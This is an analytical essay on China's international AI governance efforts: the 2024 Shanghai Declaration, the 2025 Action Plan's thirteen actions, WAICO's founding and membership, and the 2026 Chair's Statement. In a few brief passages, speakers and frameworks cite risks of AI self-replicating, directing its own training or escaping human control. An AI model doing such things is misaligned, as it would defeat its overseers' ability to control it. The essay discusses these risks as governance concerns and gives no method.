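The founders planned regular meetings between government, industry and researchers, as well as public education and dialogue with other countries. They also planned a shared collection of model cases, standards and policy tools open to peer review. They wanted the legal force of duties to depend on the level of risk. This is vague too, but a network that collects worked cases could give developers examples to copy.

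The two lists include Huawei, a SenseTime research institute, and the research arms of Alibaba and Tencent, but not the Association. All four companies belong to the Association, so its members evidently did not need it to take part in safety work.

### Reception

In the best-known comment on the Declaration, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies noted that it puts the development of the industry before security, which is rare among AI initiatives. Jin and Qian (2024) reported the remark on 5 July in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*. The remark was an observation rather than an attack, and the order and length of the Declaration's parts support it.

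Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, defended this ordering in the *People's Daily* article. Xiao argued that most developing countries have yet to benefit from AI, that safety is only one part of governance and does not belong exclusively to a club of rich countries, and that development and safety should advance together. The Declaration's preamble does join the two. Xiao has a point about whose interests the earlier summits served, but countries without an AI industry are also the least able to test a foreign model themselves, so they have more reason than most to want firm duties on its developer.

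Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor, praised the Declaration's "concrete strategies" for cooperation in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024). This praise is generous, since the text sets no deadlines or obligations. Cai also conceded that China's proposals were hard to put into practice, and blamed a lack of platforms and ideological bias against China. Some detail followed in September 2024, when the national standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework to implement the 2023 Initiative. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the framework covers misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control, though few of its technical measures address those dangers. It sorts risks by type but does not specify how severe a risk must be before stricter rules apply.

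Some researchers saw the Initiative behind the Declaration as an attempt to build a rival camp. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises this reading, in which China was responding to Western-led efforts and courting the Global South. Consistent with this reading, China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul, which *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) takes as a sign of limited consensus. Cai replies that the Declaration has no membership and anyone may cooperate. China had also co-sponsored an American UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, which it would have had less reason to do if it were intent on a separate camp.

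Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure the divide. They scored fifteen AI governance instruments, adding points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting points for emphasis on rights and safety. The 2023 Initiative scored +1.5 and Bletchley −1.0. A weakness of this method is that a text strong on both sets of themes can score the same as one weak on both. The researchers chose the fifteen instruments partly for prominence and did not include the Shanghai Declaration.

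No foreign government appears to have formally endorsed or rejected the Declaration. Xinhua reported that attendees widely endorsed it, but the foreigners it quoted mostly favoured cooperation in general. José Roberto, Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai, spoke of the gap between the Global South and developed countries and planned visits to Chinese AI institutions. George Chen, of the Washington consultancy the Asia Group, wanted a global consensus to keep AI from being weaponised. The Declaration does not mention military AI, although the Initiative calls for countries to be prudent about it and China has a separate position paper on it.

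Trade and technology outlets abroad largely accepted the text as presented. CDO Magazine's *All About Shanghai's Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) called it a five-point pledge and attributed it to the city government. New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) described it as China's "official guidelines", under a headline about the United States and China agreeing that humanity must come first, although the United States had not signed the Declaration.

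In July 2024 Yao Xu reported a positive response to the Declaration from all sides. A year later Yao and other researchers worked on a Fudan report about what had changed since, the Center for Global AI Innovation and Governance's *Emerging Trends in Global AI Governance Bilingual Edition* (2025). It includes the views of twelve experts from the UN and more than ten countries. The researchers found growing attention to the UN's role and to the gap between rich and poor countries. Both are themes of the Declaration, though it may not have caused the growing attention. The researchers also concluded that AI's safety risks were still not being adequately addressed and that global governance could fragment further. By then China had issued a more detailed Action Plan at WAIC 2025.

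## What does the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan set out, and what has come of it?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan lists thirteen proposals for international cooperation on AI. WAIC published it on 26 July 2025, the conference's opening day. At the opening ceremony, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Li's proposal became a treaty within a year. The plan's results are harder to identify, partly because it gives hardly anyone a specific task.

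### Six principles and thirteen actions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) in full the same day. Its six principles are AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The plan's actions fall into four groups.

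| Purpose | Actions | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use of AI | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Joint research; fewer technology barriers; AI in industry, farming, health care and education; early adoption by public services |
| Resources for AI | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Clean power, networks and data centres; open-source communities; shared datasets; standards for energy and water use |
| Safety and standards | 8, 10 | Common technical standards; risk assessment, testing and emergency response |
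| International cooperation | 11, 12, 13 | Support for UN bodies; help for developing countries; dialogue between companies and between researchers |

Eight of the thirteen are mainly about building and using AI, so the plan keeps the Declaration's emphasis on development.

Action 10 is the main passage on safety. It calls on countries to assess risks promptly, prepare responses to particular risks, and work towards a widely recognised safety framework. They should also explore sorting AI systems by type and level of risk, build a system for testing them, share information about threats, and develop emergency responses. The action covers data security from the collection of training data onwards, standards for secure development, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It also calls for more research into safety and into interpretability, which is the study of why a model produces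 the output it does.

Other actions also include safety proposals. Public bodies that use AI in hospitals, schools or transport should have it assessed regularly (Action 9), and open-source communities should have technical safety guidelines (Action 5). Those guidelines could matter a great deal, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, so any check has to come before release.

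The 2024 Declaration already called for traceable AI and for testing by level of risk. The Action Plan adds threat-sharing, emergency response, interpretability research and open-source safety guidelines, which are easier for an engineer or an official to start work on. For example, if a laboratory found that a model was helping people break into power stations, a threat-sharing system would let it warn its counterparts abroad before anyone else discovered this.

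In other respects, the plan covers less than the Declaration. It replaces the Declaration's list of misuses, which included disinformation and terrorism, with the general phrase "misuse and abuse". It names controllability as a principle, but none of its actions requires human control, and it does not mention weapons or AI that improves itself.

Action 8 supports dialogue between national standards bodies and names three international ones: the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), ISO (general standards) and the IEC (electrical standards). It also calls for industry to help write technical standards on security, industry and ethics faster. The Association does this kind of work in Shanghai, but the plan doesn't mention the Association or any other trade body.

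Action 12, on capacity-building, is the only action that singles out a group of countries to carry it out. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, datasets and events that match suppliers with buyers. The list also includes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results, so a developer does not have to repeat the tests in every market. A country with no testing laboratory might gain the most from this, but it would have to trust foreign testers, possibly from the country that built the model.

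The plan sets no deadlines of its own, and its only target year, 2030, comes from the UN's development agenda. The bodies it names are the three standards organisations and two UN mechanisms (a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance), and Action 10 does not name any body.

### Reception in 2025

In its *Special Edition* on WAIC 2025, Concordia AI, whose staff attended the conference, described the plan's safety proposals as detailed and read them as strong support for international measures such as joint testing. But it thought the plan's practical effect was uncertain, because it was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and no public body was assigned to carry it out.

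Many readers compared the plan with *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House had published three days earlier. The American plan consists largely of recommendations to federal agencies, so it is usually clear who should act. The Chinese plan is an appeal to the whole world, and nearly all its proposals are for things "we" should do. The White House wanted to win a technological race, export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, while the Chinese plan gives the UN the central role and offers help to poorer countries. Both plans favour open models and more research on interpretability.

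Speakers at the conference went further than the plan in discussing AI's dangers. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that humans could become unable to predict or control AI that directs its own training, according to Concordia AI. Days earlier, Chinese and foreign scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Shanghai and signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which calls for safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines on AI behaviour and research on AI that is safe by design.

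The Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, released a risk management framework for developers of general-purpose models. It sets red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI. A companion report tested 18 models against them. Concordia AI is to some extent praising its own work here, but the framework is more usable than Action 10 because developers can at least run the tests.

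### How the proposal became a treaty

When Li proposed the new organisation, its purpose was still vague. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. President Xi Jinping raised the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. In June 2026 officials were stepping up preparations. On 16 July, the day before WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

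The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

A Council of members takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. These details come from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. It lists three priorities:

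- building up AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it;
- supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

None of these involves inspecting models or writing safety rules. The guidelines that Ma put first in 2025 are no longer among the main tasks, though a working group could still take them up.

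Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and there were now 38 founding members. No other country seems to have ratified it by early December. Guo said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. It is therefore too early to judge WAICO by its results.

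### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's list of the first 37 members has sixteen countries in Asia (it counts Russia as Asian), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the larger members. The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. Thailand is also missing, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of WAIC 2026.

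SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. By standard population figures, their share of the world's population is closer to 40 per cent, and more than two fifths of the people in member countries live in China.

Among the members' leaders, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office, according to Caixin Global. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These pledges are the closest thing so far to a measurable version of Action 12. The training places can be counted in 2031, though a count will not show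 whether the trainees learned to build or test AI.

Supporters also appeal to fairness. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, wrote in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that unilateral governance was giving way to a more representative kind. The article appeared in a Chinese state outlet, but its underlying complaint is common well beyond China. Most developing countries have had little say over a technology that a few companies in two countries dominate.

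The United States was never likely to join WAICO, a Chinese-led body. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, five months before WAICO existed, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. The European Union's reasons for not joining are less clear. It has its own AI law, and many of its members already cooperate through the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so they may have seen little to gain.

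SESEC raises a concern that European governments probably share. Most WAICO members have limited technical means, so an organisation that anyone can join could still end up spreading Chinese standards. People who learn AI on Chinese models, tools and tests will tend to keep using them, whether or not anyone planned it. SESEC leaves open whether this will happen. Other outside observers focused on rivalry. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, described Xi's speech as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* makes the same point in its title.

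### A body outside the UN

Caixin Global noted that WAICO operates outside the UN system. This fits poorly with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, and with a 2025 declaration against duplication in this field by the leaders of BRICS, which includes China.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, nevertheless supported it. He attended the signing, and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this view, because the UN's panel and dialogue produce assessments and discussion but don't provide training or computing power. But the UN has its own network for building AI capacity, which China has joined, and Guterres said that the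 UN would soon propose a development fund for AI, so some overlap looks unavoidable.

In the same speech, Guterres said he wanted countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. This proposal is more specific about safety than WAICO's priorities.

### The 2026 Chair's Statement

WAIC 2026 ended with a fifteen-point statement from its chair, which Jiemian published in full as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Most points continue the themes of 2024 and 2025, but three are firmer on safety than the earlier texts.

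Point 7 calls on countries to develop laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The 2024 Declaration required human supervision only where people used AI to manage AI risks, and the 2025 plan included only a general principle of controllability. Chinese leaders had called for human control in speeches since at least 2024, so the policy predates its appearance in a WAIC text.

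Point 8 warns that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and says that leading AI firms worldwide should develop models prudently, build in guardrails and deploy them safely. It names no company. The strongest models in July 2026 were American, so the drafters may have had American laboratories chiefly in mind, though the wording does not exempt Chinese ones. The point also sets no test of prudence, so a developer could claim to have complied whether it checked a model for a week or for six months before release.

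Point 9 calls for AI agents to have clear limits on what they may decide and do, and mechanisms for tracing their behaviour and raising alerts. Their security should also be "endogenous", meaning built into the agent itself. Zhong Junhao of the Association had asked for similar built-in safeguards in March, but there is no sign that Zhong influenced the text. Tracing and alerts help people find out what an agent has done but do not stop it, and the point has no equivalent of the remote interrupt in the 2024 humanoid robot guidelines. Point 2 envisions a new economy led by AI agents.

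*New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026) summarises a Xinhua article in which Yao Xu of Fudan University treated the fifteen points as a new framework for global governance. Foreign specialists were more doubtful about the motives behind Beijing's talk of safety. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference noted reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models, but could not tell whether the cause was concern about AI escaping control or fear of losing technology to foreigners. A sensible test proposed in the forum is whether Xi's speech leads to faster technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

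### Two more action plans

The 2026 conference produced two further action plans, one on the governance of AI ethics and one on international cooperation and development. Unlike the 2025 text, the cooperation plan has an identifiable government body responsible for it. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, issued it on 17 July with other departments, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Its eight areas include data, computing power, open-source development, applications and digital talent. The Commission published ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad with the plan.

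This plan draws much more on the development half of the 2025 text than on the safety half. It does call for open-source communities to be secure and well governed, which echoes Action 5. But a ministry responsible for economic planning is a more obvious choice to oversee data centres and training schemes than to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### A Chinese account of the first year

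The fullest Chinese review of the period is *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), which a team led by Yao Xu published in July. The team has a stake in the subject because it belongs to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists among the initiatives launched at the conference's opening.

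Yao's team argues that since the plan appeared, global governance has begun to move from principles to institutions and projects. Some of the evidence comes from the UN, where the scientific panel now exists, with 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. A second will follow in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Action 11 supported both mechanisms. But UN members had already agreed to create them in the September 2024 Global Digital Compact, so they would very likely exist without the plan.

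Within China, Yao's team cites a second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which has more on risk classification and technical measures, and new initiatives on open-source cooperation and the use of AI across industries. Of these steps, the framework is closest to Action 10, but it is a domestic document, and Action 10 called for international testing and threat-sharing. The review's opening summary of results mentions no working system for either.

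The team describes a new stage of "equal emphasis on development and security", but also finds that security has lost ground in national policies since 2025. It attributes much of this to Western governments, noting that the summits in Paris and India concentrated on innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because China's own follow-up, in WAICO and the cooperation plan, has also leaned heavily towards development.

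The team is more self-critical about help for poorer countries than official statements usually are. It warns that selling equipment and running short courses can create new forms of dependence, and recommends local computing, local-language models and tools for evaluating safety. Its own example of Malaysia shows how hard it is to avoid dependence. The team praises the country for building a "sovereign" AI system, but it runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Malaysia keeps control of its data and can freely adapt open models, which is valuable, but it still depends on a foreign supplier for the next generation of chips.

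The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk framework, Fudan's centre reviewed the Action Plan's first year, and Shanghai's leaders addressed the 2025 safety plenary and ministerial meeting. But there is no known account of the Association helping to draft the Action Plan, the WAICO agreement or the Chair's Statement.
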